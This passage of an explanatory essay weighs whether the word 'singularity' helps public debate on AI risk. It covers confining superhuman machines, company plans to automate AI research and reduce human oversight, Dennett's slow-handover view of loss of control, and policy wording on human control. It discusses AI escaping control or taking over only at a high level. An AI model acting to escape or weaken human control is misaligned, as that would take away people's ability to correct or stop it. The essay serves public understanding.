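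### Does the word help?

Defenders of the word "singularity" can point out that it drew attention to a real danger decades early. In 1993, when no computer could hold a conversation, Vinge wrote about confining a superhuman machine. The Singularity Summit later gave researchers a place to discuss the subject when many of their colleagues thought it absurd. AI companies now routinely work on some of the questions they raised there, such as how to give a machine good aims and keep them intact.

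The term also attracted people who wanted to build AI. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and his fund became an early investor in DeepMind. The publicity helped to start one of the companies now competing to build advanced AI. Nobody can say whether the world would be safer if fewer people had heard of the singularity in 2010. Companies might have built the same systems a few years later, when fewer people had thought about the dangers.

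A common complaint is that the word "singularity" makes the outcome seem inevitable, as if it were something that just happens to people. Altman's remark in July that the singularity had already arrived likewise implies that nobody has anything left to decide. Yet four days later he said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Anyone who believes that AI companies could slow down, together or under a treaty, has to regard the speed of progress as partly a choice.

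Piper's article on recursive self-improvement does not discuss the word "singularity", but it is the best account of what the word can lead readers to overlook. She describes recursive self-improvement as a business plan, with deadlines and budgets. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over six months, it increased by a hundredfold the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding. Both OpenAI and Anthropic intend to give AI most of the work of developing its successors and reduce people to reading reports and checking that the systems are still on task. She thinks that the public does not know this and would try to stop it if it did. Because people made these plans, voters can ask them to change course.

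Her evidence does not fully support her title. The companies plan to reduce human oversight, but they do not plan to lose the ability to correct their systems or shut them down. In the table's terms, they are aiming for explosive progress while keeping control. People disagree about whether that is achievable with so little human oversight, and Piper is right that the companies should not settle the question alone.

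The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the idea of the singularity drew attention away from present harms. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he compared it to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to spread and a thrilling ending in which robots rule the world. He was more worried that people would hand authority to machines that did not understand what they were doing. That would also be a loss of control, but it would be much more like the slow handover of the power grid than an intelligence explosion, and people who expect only a sudden takeover could miss it.

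Some evidence contradicts the general charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms. Similarly, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the Quinnipiac poll, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Legislators and funders could still be distracted, because they have limited time and money to divide between catastrophic risks and immediate harms.

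The word "singularity" has largely disappeared from policy. The petition, the Beijing red lines and the British announcement refer instead to automated research, self-improvement and human control. But the new vocabulary is ambiguous too. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published in Fortune, reports that some AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to the next model and others only for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used the broad sense when he said that it had been going on for years. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, meant full autonomy when he called it probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Depending on the definition, a law against "recursive self-improvement" would forbid either a routine practice or something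 that no company says it has achieved. Legislators would do better to follow the Beijing scientists and name the act they want to prevent, which is building a more capable system without a person's informed approval.
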